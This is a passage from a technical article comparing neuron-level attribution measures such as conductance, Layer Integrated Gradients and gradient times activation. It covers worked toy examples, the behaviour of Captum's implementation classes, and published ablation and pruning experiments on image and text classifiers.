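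For example, let h1 = max(x, 0), h2 = max(−x, 0) and F = h1·h2. The two neurons are never on together, so the output is 0 for every x. Between the baseline x = −1 and the input x = 1, the activations go from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Both neurons have a conductance of 0, because each one changes only while the other is off. Layer Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the activations, which passes through (1/2, 1/2), where F would be 1/4. It gives h1 a score of 1/2 and h2 a score of −1/2. These scores add up to 0, as they should, but they reflect an interaction that never happens in this network.

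The method is still useful when the question is only about the upper layers. For studying how a classifier's last few layers use the features they receive, the straight line between two sets of features is as natural a choice as the straight line between two images. The method is a poor guide to how credit flows from the input, because it uses nothing from the lower layers except the two sets of activations they produce.

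When a skip connection bypasses the layer, Layer Integrated Gradients can give a neuron a score that differs from its conductance. Captum overwrites the layer's activations while the rest of the network still receives the actual input, so anything that bypasses the layer keeps its final value. Suppose h = x and F = x·h, where the factor x reaches the output by a bypass. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the conductance of h is 1/2, and the other half of the credit goes through the bypass. Layer Integrated Gradients holds the bypass at 1 and gives h a score of 1, which is the effect of resetting the whole layer to its baseline activations rather than the layer's share of the change in output. Checking that the scores add up to the change in output would not reveal this difference, because the output also rises by 1.

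### Where these measures coincide

Total conductance is the same whether a neuron is read before or after its activation function, but the other measures depend on this choice. Let z2 = 2·x2 − 1 be the weighted sum inside h2. It goes from −1 to 1, and the output's gradient with respect to it is zero until the ReLU switches on.

| Measure | h1 and h2, after the ReLU | h1 and z2, before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
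| Internal influence | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/8 |
| Average gradient times change | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Total conductance | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 and 3/4 |

Before the ReLU, three of the four measures agree exactly. This holds beyond the example because each weighted sum in the first hidden layer is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When the input moves in a straight line at a constant rate, the weighted sums do too, so the activation path is the straight line that Layer Integrated Gradients uses. The constant rate also makes the covariance zero. In deeper layers, the inputs have already passed through a nonlinear function, so the three measures generally differ.

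If a layer has a single neuron h = x² and the output is F = h², the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Conductance and Layer Integrated Gradients both give h a score of 1, as any complete method must when there is only one neuron. The average gradient times the change in h gives only 2/3, because the gradient 2h averages 2/3 over the line in x. This differs from the other two scores because h, although its path is straight, does not change at a constant rate as x increases.

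### Two meanings of "Neuron Integrated Gradients"

Neuron Integrated Gradients is the name Shrikumar and colleagues gave to their fast way of computing total conductance. In their sense, it gives each neuron one number for its contribution to the target output.

Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation uses the same name for something else, which is ordinary IG with the neuron's own activation as the target output. It answers the question of which input features made the neuron as active as it is. The result is one number per input feature, and the numbers add up to the change in the neuron's activation:

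| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum's Neuron Integrated Gradients for h1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neuron conductance for h1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Captum's Neuron Integrated Gradients for h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron conductance for h2 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Neuron Integrated Gradients doesn't use any part of the network above the neuron, so a neuron that has no effect on the network's output can still have large scores. For the same reason, its function has no argument for choosing the target class, while the function for neuron conductance does.

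In the table, each pair of rows differs only by a constant factor, so a heat map of the pixels would look the same for both measures. The two measures are proportional whenever ∂F/∂h is constant along the line, and they can also be proportional by symmetry, as with h1, but in general they aren't. Let a neuron compute h = x1 + max(2·x2 − 1, 0) and let F = max(h − 1, 0), with the same baseline and input as before. Each feature raises the activation by 1 in total, so Captum's Neuron Integrated Gradients gives both a score of 1. But the output stays at 0 until h exceeds 1, which happens at α = 2/3. In the last third of the line, x2 raises the activation twice as fast as x1, so the neuron conductances are 1/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2.

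The two measures suit different steps of an investigation. Leino and colleagues first found the neurons with the highest internal influence, then measured which pixels affected those neurons and brightened the pixels accordingly. For a picture of a sports car, the pixel maps for the two most influential units in one layer highlighted a wheel and the side of the car. When they changed the quantity of interest to "sports car" minus "convertible", the map for the most influential unit highlighted the hard roof. These maps, like Captum's version, describe what a neuron detects. Finding which pixels affected the class score through the neuron requires neuron conductance.

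### Integrated Gradients along one neuron

The last measure varies a single neuron and leaves the others in its layer at their actual values. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used it to look for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they took the probability of the correct answer as the target output. The score of a neuron with activation h is

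h · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h with the neuron set to α·h) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from zero to its actual activation, and the integral collects the gradient on the way. But the neuron is now the only thing that changes, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the result must be

F(x) − F(x with h set to 0)

This is exactly the effect of ablating the neuron to zero, so single-neuron IG with enough steps computes the ablation effect indirectly. For F = h² at h = 3, it gives the true drop of 9, whereas gradient times activation gave 18.

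In the example network, both neurons score 1, the same as with gradient times activation, because F is linear in each neuron when the other is fixed. The scores add up to 2 rather than 1 because each is computed along its own path, with the other neuron fully on, instead of along a single path from the baseline to the input.

The single-neuron IG scores can also add up to too little. Suppose F = min(h1 + h2, 1) and both activations are 1. Either neuron alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so single-neuron IG gives both a score of 0. If both rise evenly from zero, conductance gives each 1/2. Single-neuron IG is the better choice for checking whether one neuron is indispensable, and conductance is better for finding where the output came from.

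Taken literally, the formula also requires a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps for the integral, while direct ablation needs one forward pass per neuron and no gradients. The version of BERT they studied has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, or 36,864 in total. At 20 steps and 9 prompts per fact, varying the neurons one by one takes about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. They report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, which would mean about half a million calculations per second.

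That speed is hard to believe. More likely, the software scales all the neurons of a layer together, which needs only 2,160 calculations. The scores would then be Layer Integrated Gradients with zero activations as the starting point. In the example network they would be 1/2 and 1/2, and they would no longer equal the effect of ablating one neuron.

Arora and colleagues' account of a related method, IG-activations, raises the same doubt about whether the method changes one neuron at a time or the whole layer. Their formula varies a single neuron, from its activation on a contrasting input to its actual activation, yet they count 10 backward passes for the method, against one for another method that scores all neurons at once. Anyone reusing such code may want to check which it does.

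Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose scores were at least a fifth of the highest and that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact. They then changed those neurons and compared the effect with that of changing neurons they selected in the same way, but with activation alone as the score.

| Change to the neurons | Selected by the IG score | Selected by activation |
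|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | correct answer 29.03% less probable | 1.47% less probable |
| Activations doubled | 31.17% more probable | 1.27% less probable |

Setting neurons to zero is a weak test of a score that is supposed to equal the effect of doing so. It mainly confirms that the effects persist when several neurons are set to zero together. Doubling their activations gives better evidence, because the integral covers only activations between zero and the actual value, and doubling goes outside that range.

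Dai and colleagues also make the broader claim that these neurons store facts, which their measure can't establish. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) challenges this claim. According to a University of Toronto page about the paper, editing the neurons shifts probabilities considerably but not enough to change the model's answer, and neurons found with purely linguistic tasks are localised in much the same way as those found with factual ones. The first finding is compatible with Dai and colleagues' result, because an answer with a probability of 0.60 that loses 29% of it still has 0.43, and may well remain the model's first choice.

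### The measures side by side

All values in the table are for the example network with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1), and activations read after the ReLU. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

| Measure | Where the gradients come from | Reference point | Sum equals the change in output? | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | the actual input only | zero activation | no, 2 | 1 | 1 |
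| Total conductance (Shrikumar and colleagues' Neuron Integrated Gradients) | the activation path, weighted by the neuron's movement | baseline input | yes | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Internal influence on the straight line | the activation path, weighted evenly in α | baseline input, used only to choose the points | no, 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average gradient times change in activation | the activation path, weighted evenly in α | baseline input | no, 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
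| Layer Integrated Gradients | a straight line between two sets of activations | activations at the baseline input | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Captum's Neuron Integrated Gradients | the straight line between inputs, with the neuron as target | baseline input | no, the sum is the change in the neuron's activation | 1/2 for x1, 1/2 for x2 | 0 for x1, 1 for x2 |
| Integrated Gradients along one neuron | that neuron's own path, with the others fixed | zero activation | no, 2 | 1 | 1 |

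## Computing the scores with Captum

Captum is a library for PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Captum* as a set of generic implementations, meaning that the same code works on many kinds of model. Three of its classes compute the scores discussed so far.

| Class | Measure | Result for one input |
|---|---|---|
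| LayerGradientXActivation | gradient times activation | one score per neuron in the layer |
| LayerConductance | total conductance | one score per neuron in the layer |
| NeuronConductance | neuron conductance for one chosen neuron | one score per input feature |

Captum's current release is 0.9.0, dated 17 April 2026 on piwheels' *captum* page. The steps below follow source code from before that release. The defaults for NeuronConductance are the same in Captum's later documentation, but internal details may have changed and are worth checking against the installed version.

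### One pass for gradient times activation

LayerGradientXActivation needs no baseline and no steps:

```
run the network on x and record the layer's activations h
g = gradient of the target output with respect to h
return g * h
```

The multiplication is element by element, so the result has the same shape as the layer's activations. Captum also accepts a list of layers and returns a set of scores for each. If the user sets `multiply_by_inputs=False`, the class skips the multiplication and returns only the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron rather than estimating the neuron's contribution.

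### Total conductance for a whole layer

LayerConductance uses the path form of conductance, which multiplies changes in activation by gradients:

```
choose n_steps + 1 values of α between 0 and 1
for each α:
    run the network on x' + α(x - x')
    record the activations h[α] and the gradients g[α]
scores = 0
for each pair of neighbouring values a, b:
    scores += g[a] * (h[b] - h[a])
return scores
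```

By default `n_steps` is 50, so the network runs on 51 inputs. Captum takes the gradient in each product from the start of the step, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues took it from the end, so setting `n_steps=1` doesn't reproduce gradient times activation.

The `method` argument has five options, and the default is Gauss-Legendre quadrature. It places more points near the ends of the line and weights each point so that the weighted sum is exact for polynomials up to a high degree. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page describes it as the fastest of the five to converge, but that advantage depends on the weights. LayerConductance discards the weights and keeps only the positions of the points, so in this class `method` only determines where the steps begin and end.

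The positions of the points still matter because LayerConductance doesn't count any change in activation before the first point or after the last. tdhook, another Python library, contains an adapted copy of the function that chooses the positions, and in that copy the Gauss-Legendre points exclude both ends of the line. With 51 points, the first is at about α = 0.0005 and the last at about 0.9995. The `riemann_trapezoid` option spaces the points evenly and includes both ends. The `riemann_left` option stops 1/51 short of the input, and `riemann_right` starts 1/51 after the baseline.

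The missing stretch is usually harmless, but it can contain most of the change in the output. In the earlier normalisation example, F = h1/(h1 + h2 + c), c is 0.0001 and the activations h1 and h2 rise in proportion from 0 to 3 and 1 respectively. By the first Gauss-Legendre point, the output has already reached 0.72, close to its final value of 0.75. Evenly spaced points do far worse. The gradient for h1 at the baseline is 10,000 and h1 rises by 0.06 in the first step, so that step alone gives h1 a score of 600.

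### Conductance through one neuron

NeuronConductance follows the original definition, with separate derivatives for the two halves of the route:

```
choose n_steps values of α, each with a weight w
total = 0
for each α:
    run the network on x' + α(x - x')
    up = gradient of the target output with respect to the neuron
    down = gradient of the neuron with respect to each input feature
    total += w * up * down
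return total * (x - x')
```

Here `up` is a single number and `down` has one number per feature. With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, Captum leaves out the last multiplication and returns the weighted average of the gradient through the neuron.

The factor `up` is why the class needs a target whenever the network has more than one output. Captum's general description of neuron attribution, as the contribution of input features to a neuron's activation, covers only `down`. The toy network in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* shows how this description can mislead. One of its neurons computes x3 − x1, which passes through a ReLU and contributes to the first output with weight −2. For the input (0.689, 0.074, 0.867), x3 raises the neuron's activation, but the neuron conductance for x3 is negative (−1.6811 in the printed output) because the neuron lowers the first output. With `target=1`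 it would be positive, because the neuron's weight on the second output is +1.

The user picks the neuron with a selector, which is an integer if the layer is a plain list of neurons, or a tuple of channel, row and column, such as (4, 1, 2), if the layer is convolutional. Counting starts at 0, so `neuron_selector=1` selects the second neuron, although the toy example describes it as the first.

A selector can also be a function, but it must return one neuron and not a sum or average of several. Captum allows sums in Neuron Integrated Gradients, which needs only the gradient of the sum with respect to the input. NeuronConductance applies the selector to the gradients of the target output as well. If it adds up h1 and h2 in the example network, the code computes

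(∂F/∂h1 + ∂F/∂h2) · (∂h1/∂xᵢ + ∂h2/∂xᵢ)

This includes products of one neuron's effect on the output and another neuron's response to the input, such as ∂F/∂h1 · ∂h2/∂xᵢ. With enough steps, x1 would get 0.375 and x2 would get 1.625, but the correct values for the two neurons together are 0.125 and 0.875. The code issues a warning whenever the selector is a function, but it can't detect whether the function adds neurons up. The safe way to score a group is to call the class once per neuron and add the results.

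### Passes and memory

The table compares the computing resources needed for one 32 × 32 colour image and the 12,288-neuron layer from Captum's documentation, with default settings.

| Class | Forward passes | Gradients | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerGradientXActivation | 1 | 1 from the output back to the layer | 12,288 |
| LayerConductance | 51 | 51 from the output back to the layer | 12,288 |
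| NeuronConductance | 50 | 50 from the output back to the layer, 50 from the neuron back to the input | 3,072 |

The last row is for a single neuron. Scoring every neuron in the layer this way would take 12,288 calls and 614,400 forward passes. A sensible order is to rank the layer's neurons with LayerConductance first and then run NeuronConductance on the top few.

Both conductance classes run these passes together by putting all the interpolated inputs into one batch. This is fast on a graphics processor but needs roughly 50 times the memory of an ordinary pass. With 32 images, LayerConductance makes a batch of 1,632. The `internal_batch_size` argument splits this batch into smaller ones. For LayerConductance it must be at least twice the number of images, because each change in activation is computed from two neighbouring points. NeuronConductance treats each point separately, so its minimum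 is the number of images.

### Why the two conductance classes disagree

NeuronConductance's scores should sum over the input features to the neuron's total conductance, which LayerConductance also returns. In practice the two results differ slightly because LayerConductance uses the actual change in activation between two points, while NeuronConductance estimates that change from the slope at one point. The results are equal only if the activation changes linearly or in the limit of very small steps.

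The classes also use different points by default. NeuronConductance's documentation gives Gauss-Legendre as the default method, but the function's signature sets `riemann_trapezoid`, which is the value Python uses.

The trapezoid weights also introduce an error. Fifty evenly spaced points divide the line into 49 intervals, so an ordinary trapezoid rule would give each interior point a weight of 1/49 and each endpoint half of that. Captum's helper function uses 1/50 and 1/100 instead, as does the copy in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*. These weights add up to 0.98, so the scores are 2% too small even when the gradient is constant. Gauss-Legendre weights avoid this error because they add up to 1.

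The next table gives the scores, worked out from the code, for the example network with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The NeuronConductance scores are sums over the two input features.

| Class and method | n_steps | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerConductance, Gauss-Legendre (default) | 50 | 0.2375 | 0.7369 | 0.9744 |
| LayerConductance, trapezoid | 50 | 0.2400 | 0.7400 | 0.9800 |
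| NeuronConductance, trapezoid (default) | 50 | 0.2451 | 0.7351 | 0.9802 |
| NeuronConductance, Gauss-Legendre | 50 | 0.2501 | 0.7501 | 1.0002 |
| LayerConductance, Gauss-Legendre (default) | 500 | 0.2488 | 0.7488 | 0.9975 |
| NeuronConductance, trapezoid (default) | 500 | 0.2495 | 0.7485 | 0.9980 |
| Exact | | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

NeuronConductance is much more accurate with Gauss-Legendre because it uses the quadrature weights, so it is worth setting `method="gausslegendre"` explicitly. LayerConductance is slightly less accurate with Gauss-Legendre than with evenly spaced points, because the steps in the middle of the line are longer. With ten times as many steps, both classes come within about 0.0015 of the exact values.

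Another way to improve LayerConductance, which takes less computation, is to run it again with the input and the baseline swapped. The path then runs backwards, so the gradient at the start of each step is the one that was at the end before, and every change in activation reverses its sign. Subtracting the swapped scores from the original ones and halving the result therefore averages the two choices of gradient. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the scores for h1 are 0.24 and −0.26, and half the difference is exactly 0.25. The two runs together take about as long as one run with 100 steps, which would give 0.245.

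The printed results for Captum's toy network contain the same kinds of error. The exact total conductance of the neuron that computes x3 − x1 is −0.356, but the printed values are −0.3488 from LayerConductance and 1.3358 − 1.6811 = −0.3453 from NeuronConductance. At the all-zero baseline, the neuron's weighted sum is exactly 0, and PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0. NeuronConductance therefore loses the first point's weight of 0.01 in addition to the missing 0.02, which leaves 97% of the exact value. LayerConductance loses the first of its 50 steps, which leaves 98%.

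Only evenly spaced points can produce that 98%, so the printed output doesn't match the current default, Gauss-Legendre. Gauss-Legendre points start just above zero, where the ReLU is already on, and would give −0.3555. Gradient times activation gives the exact −0.356 in a single pass, because the only non-zero biases in this network are constants added to the outputs.

### The convergence delta

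Of the three classes, only LayerConductance can return its error. With `return_convergence_delta=True`, it also returns, for each input, the sum of the layer's scores minus (F(x) − F(x′)). For the example network, the default settings give 0.9744 − 1 = −0.0256. The toy network's printed deltas are 0.0630 and 0.1084, each about 2% of the change in the output.

If the delta doesn't shrink as `n_steps` grows, the likely cause is a path that bypasses the layer, such as a skip connection. A small delta doesn't prove that the individual scores are accurate, because it measures only the error in their total, and errors in different neurons' scores can cancel. A better test is to run the class again with twice as many steps and compare the individual scores.

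NeuronConductance has no delta because its scores should add up to the neuron's total conductance, which can't be computed from the outputs at the two ends of the line alone. Their sum can instead be checked against the neuron's score from LayerConductance, computed with plenty of steps.

### Settings to check before comparing scores

Both conductance classes use a baseline of zero for every input feature unless the user supplies another. They interpolate between the baseline and the input, so the input features must be able to take intermediate values. Token IDs are discrete, so a text model has to receive embeddings instead.

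Some models take more than one input. Anything passed as `additional_forward_args` stays fixed along the path, so it gets no credit, and the completeness check covers only the change in output due to the other inputs.

Captum's attribution classes attribute the output of whatever function the user supplies. The classifier in Captum's examples returns class probabilities, so a user who copies those examples attributes an output after the softmax. To attribute the class score before the softmax, the user has to supply a version of the model without the softmax.

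Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation describes another option, `attribute_to_layer_input`, which scores a layer's inputs instead of its outputs. In PyTorch, a convolution and the ReLU after it are often separate layers. The convolution's output is then the weighted sum before the ReLU, so scoring it gives the same result as scoring the ReLU's input. Scoring before the ReLU instead of after it slightly changes LayerConductance's approximation. With 50 evenly spaced steps, h2 in the example network scores 0.74 after its ReLU and 0.72 before it.

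The model should also be in evaluation mode, which Captum's toy example sets with `model.eval()`. In training mode, dropout switches off random neurons, and batch normalisation uses averages over the current batch. That batch consists of interpolated copies of the input, so the copies would affect one another's activations.

The conductance classes accept a `grad_kwargs` argument, meant to pass options to PyTorch's gradient function. LayerConductance ignores it. NeuronConductance uses it only when `internal_batch_size` is not set, so setting `internal_batch_size` to save memory can also change how the code computes the gradients.

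## How well the scores predict what happens when neurons are removed

Researchers can check a neuron's score directly by switching the neuron off (ablation) and comparing the resulting change in the target output with the score. Three teams tested conductance this way between 2018 and 2022, and two of them also tested gradient times activation or its variant. Their networks are small or old by current standards, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

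### Removing one filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues began with Inception, a convolutional image classifier with 5,484 filters in its hidden layers. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and removed each one separately. To remove a filter, they set its bias to minus infinity, which keeps its ReLU output at zero everywhere in the image. They recorded how much each removal lowered the top class's score before the softmax, then repeated the process for the other attribution scores.

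Their second network classifies reviews as positive or negative. It has 256 filters, each covering three to six neighbouring words. Each filter's strongest response goes to a layer of ten neurons, which feeds the output. For this network they used 100 texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the effect of removing the filter.

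| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation made the best predictions on both networks, although Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote the paper to argue for conductance. This makes sense, because gradient times activation is a first-order estimate of how the output changes when a neuron is set to zero. The estimate has few sources of error in the sentiment network, where only ten neurons and the output lie above the filters. The result for Inception is more impressive, because removing a filter in an early layer switches off neurons at hundreds of positions at once, and many layers follow.

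The test also put conductance at a disadvantage because removing a filter sets its activation to zero, while conductance measures the change from the filter's activation at the baseline input. For the negation neuron in the film-review classifier, setting the activation to zero would lower the output by 3, but the conductance is 2.25 because the neuron was already partly active at the baseline.

The correlations also have limits. Each one seems to use the ten filters that its own score ranked highest for each image, so the four correlations for Inception describe different sets of filters. Looking only at the top ten can also make a score seem worse than it is, because a score may separate important from unimportant filters well but order the important ones badly. Correlation also ignores scale, so a score that was always half the true effect would get a perfect 1.

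The negative correlation for internal influence on the sentiment network is hard to explain. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that internal influence leaves out two factors that conductance includes, and that one of them, the word embedding, is mostly negative. But gradient times activation also leaves out the embedding, and its correlation was 0.99. If the filters use ReLUs, as the paper implies, gradient times activation always has the sign of the gradient at the input. The average gradient would then correlate negatively with the removal effects only if the gradients changed greatly between baseline and input, or if the filters the output was most sensitive to were also the least active. The paper doesn't report which happened.

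### Removing filters until the prediction changes

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many high-conductance filters they had to remove from Inception before its prediction changed. The average was 3.7 and the maximum was 16, with ten or fewer being enough for 97 of the 100 images. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images.

This is good evidence that conductance finds filters on which a prediction depends. Conductance might also be expected to beat gradient times activation on this kind of test, because the test removes several filters together and the conductances of a layer add up to the change in the output. But the paper leaves out this comparison, the most important one, because it gives no count for gradient times activation.

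### Choosing filters that recognise a class

In another experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues used the scores to select filters rather than remove them. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two of random classes. For each class, they averaged every filter's score over about 30 training images. They kept the few filters with the highest averages for any class, trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone and tested it on new images. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

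The table gives the accuracy over all four sets, in per cent.

| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Conductance leads in every column, but its lead over gradient times activation shrinks from 12 points with 5 filters to 3.4 with 20. The test sets were small. The water vessel set probably had 82 test images, since all its percentages are multiples of 1/82. If the other sets were about as large, a lead of 3.4 points is roughly 11 images out of 330. In the water vessel set, internal influence beat conductance by a single image with 15 filters. The lead with 5 filters is harder to attribute to chance. On one of the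 random sets, conductance reached 88.10% and gradient times activation 67.86%.

Saturation may explain why conductance does better here and worse at predicting removal, though Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose several filters all respond strongly to meerkats and any one of them is enough to keep the "meerkat" score high. Removing one filter then has almost no effect, and gradient times activation predicts this correctly because the gradient for each is near zero. But it also gives low scores to filters that would help a new classifier recognise meerkats. Conductance scores these filters higher because it includes the part of the path on which they raised the "meerkat" score.

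The selected filters seem to respond to appearance rather than to the class itself. A filter selected for "meerkat" also had high conductance for a picture of a titi, a small monkey, and one selected for "cheeseburger" had high conductance for a bagel.

### Filters for praise, criticism and negation

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked the sign of each filter's conductance in the sentiment network on about 4,000 texts, counting values within 0.01 of zero as neutral. Very few filters had positive conductance on some texts and negative conductance on others. The researchers call this a division of labour, with most filters contributing to either positive or negative sentiment.

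The network's design may explain part of this pattern. If the filters fed straight into the output, the gradient for each would be its weight, which doesn't depend on the text. A filter whose activation rose from the baseline would then have conductance of the same sign on every text, whatever the network had learned. The real network has ten neurons between the filters and the output, which leaves some room for the sign to change, but not much.

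The filters also have opposing effects within a single text. Dhamdhere and colleagues summed the signed effects of removing each filter, then divided the absolute value of that sum by the sum of the effects' absolute values. The ratio would be 1 if all the effects had the same sign, but it was far below 1 for most of the 100 texts, so the final score is what remains after large positive and negative effects cancel. They also found that many filters matter for each text, whereas in Inception a handful did.

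To look for negation, they ran the network on "this is not good" and found three filters whose high conductance came mainly from the words "not good". They then searched the 4,000 texts for others that gave these filters high conductance. Many of the texts they found contained a negation or played something down, such as a review that called a flawed film "nothing if not sincere", but a few did neither. A second search, starting from "not bad", found filters that were more narrowly focused on negation.

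Dhamdhere and colleagues give evidence that some filters contribute strongly to the output on texts with negations. This is weaker than their conclusion that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it. They chose the texts because the filters scored highly on them, and they don't report how many negated sentences the filters missed. They also didn't run the natural test of removing the filters and checking whether the network then classified "not good" as positive.

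### DeepLIFT and the handwritten digits

Shrikumar and colleagues changed the test in ways that suit conductance better. In each of two convolutional layers of a digit classifier, they picked the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those for a black image. They reset all of these neurons together to their black-image activations rather than to zero. The target output was the top class's score minus the average score of all classes. For each method, they summed the scores of the reset neurons and compared the total with the actual change in the output. All the methods were therefore tested on the same neurons, and the error reflected the size of the scores as well as their order.

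The comparison included DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes. Its scores for a layer also add up to the change in the output. DeepLIFT has two rules for nonlinear functions. The Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its weighted sum and uses this ratio in place of the slope in backpropagation. The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative contributions to the weighted sum separately. It measures the effect of adding each one before and after the other, and averages the two results.

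The earlier function F = max(h1 − h2, 0), with activations of 3 and 1 and a reference of zero for both, shows how Rescale and RevealCancel differ. The weighted sum and the output both change by 2, so the Rescale ratio is 1 and the scores are 3 and −1, the same as conductance. Under RevealCancel, the positive part raises the output by 3 if added first and by 2 if added second, for an average of 2.5. The negative part has no effect if added first and lowers the output by 1 if added second, for an average of −0.5. Removing h1 alone lowers the output by 2, so RevealCancel's 2.5 is the better estimate for that neuron. Removing h2 alone raises the output by 1, so the Rescale score of −1 is exact and RevealCancel is off by 0.5.

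The table gives the average absolute error in each layer and the running time for the whole comparison.

| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
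| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |

DeepLIFT's default settings use RevealCancel in the fully connected layers and Rescale in the convolutional ones. Nearly all of DeepLIFT's advantage comes from RevealCancel, since with Rescale alone it does about as well as conductance and the gradient method. RevealCancel helps most in the second layer, where it cuts the error by more than 40%.

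The error for conductance comes from resetting only some of the neurons, not from approximating the integral, since taking ten times as many steps didn't reduce it. If Shrikumar and colleagues had reset the whole layer, the conductances would have added up to the exact change in the output, and so would the DeepLIFT scores. With only a tenth of the layer reset, the effect depends on how those neurons interact with the rest. The paper doesn't report how large the actual changes in the output were, so an error of 458 could be a small fraction of them or most of them.

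The running times overstate how much computation conductance needs. The code processed one image at a time, and using ten times as many steps only doubled the running time, so overhead accounted for much of it. Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would make conductance faster, but it would still need several backward passes, compared with one for DeepLIFT.

They still don't recommend DeepLIFT in all cases, because it is not implementation invariant. No score for hidden neurons is fully implementation invariant, but if a programmer rewrites the layers above a neuron without changing what they compute, the neuron's conductance stays the same, while its DeepLIFT score may change.

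### Pruning ResNet-152

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on ResNet-152, a much deeper image classifier. They averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images, using the network's confidence in the correct class as the target output and a black image as the baseline. Then they ranked the neurons in a layer, set more and more of them to zero, and measured accuracy on test images.

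In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, and removing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than removing neurons at random. In the dense layer just before the output, the order of removal made little difference. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that importance is spread evenly there, which they think is likely in a classifier with 1,000 classes.

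In their next experiment, they averaged the conductances over pictures of lemons only and ranked the neurons again. This time the order mattered in the dense layer too. Removing the top neurons reduced accuracy on lemons much faster than on the median class. When they removed neurons from the bottom of the list instead, accuracy was higher on lemons than on the median class, although it had been much lower under random removal. These results point to a more specific explanation for the dense layer. Its neurons may differ a lot in importance for any one class, but the differences may disappear in an average over a thousand classes.

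In the convolutional layer, removing the neurons that ranked lowest for lemons soon made the network very accurate on lemons, while accuracy on the median class fell lower than it did when neurons were removed at random. The high accuracy on lemons is less impressive than it sounds, because the test counts only how many lemons the network recognises. A damaged network that answered "lemon" to almost everything would score nearly perfectly. The result still shows that the ranking separates neurons that support "lemon" from those that support other classes.

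These experiments compare conductance only with random removal, not with gradient times activation or plain activation. They show that conductance is informative about a neuron's importance, but they don't show that it is more informative than a simpler score.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested the scores for one region of an image differently, by removing neurons and recomputing the Integrated Gradients (IG) attributions to see whether credit moved out of the region. For the photograph of two traffic lights described earlier, they continued beyond the first 1% of neurons. When they removed neurons in order of their share for the light on the right, the sum of the attributions inside the region became negative while the sum outside stayed positive, and the network kept much of its confidence until about half the layer was gone. When they removed neurons in order of total conductance, both sums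 fluctuated briefly and then went to zero.

A photograph of a fireboat gave a weaker result. After they removed the top 1% of neurons for the water jets on the left, the attributions scattered a little but were still concentrated on those jets. Their best evidence comes from a small network that classifies clothing, where they averaged each neuron's share for the heel over all the pictures of sneakers. On average over 64 test pictures, removing the top neurons lowered the attribution to the heel and raised it elsewhere, and the gap persisted as they removed more neurons.

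These tests measure the effect of removing neurons with IG itself, so they check whether region scores predict changes in another attribution by the same method. They don't establish that the network stopped using the heel. One way to test that would be to cover the heel in the picture, before and after removing the neurons, and compare how much the output changes each time.

### Is removing one neuron a fair test?

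Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that their test artificially favours gradient times activation. They say that removing filters one at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient, so a score built on the gradient is bound to agree with the test. They still consider the test useful for distinguishing both gradient times activation and conductance from internal influence and activation.

The example network, with its output h1·h2, shows what they have in mind.

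| Neurons set to zero | Actual fall in the output | Sum of gradient times activation | Sum of conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

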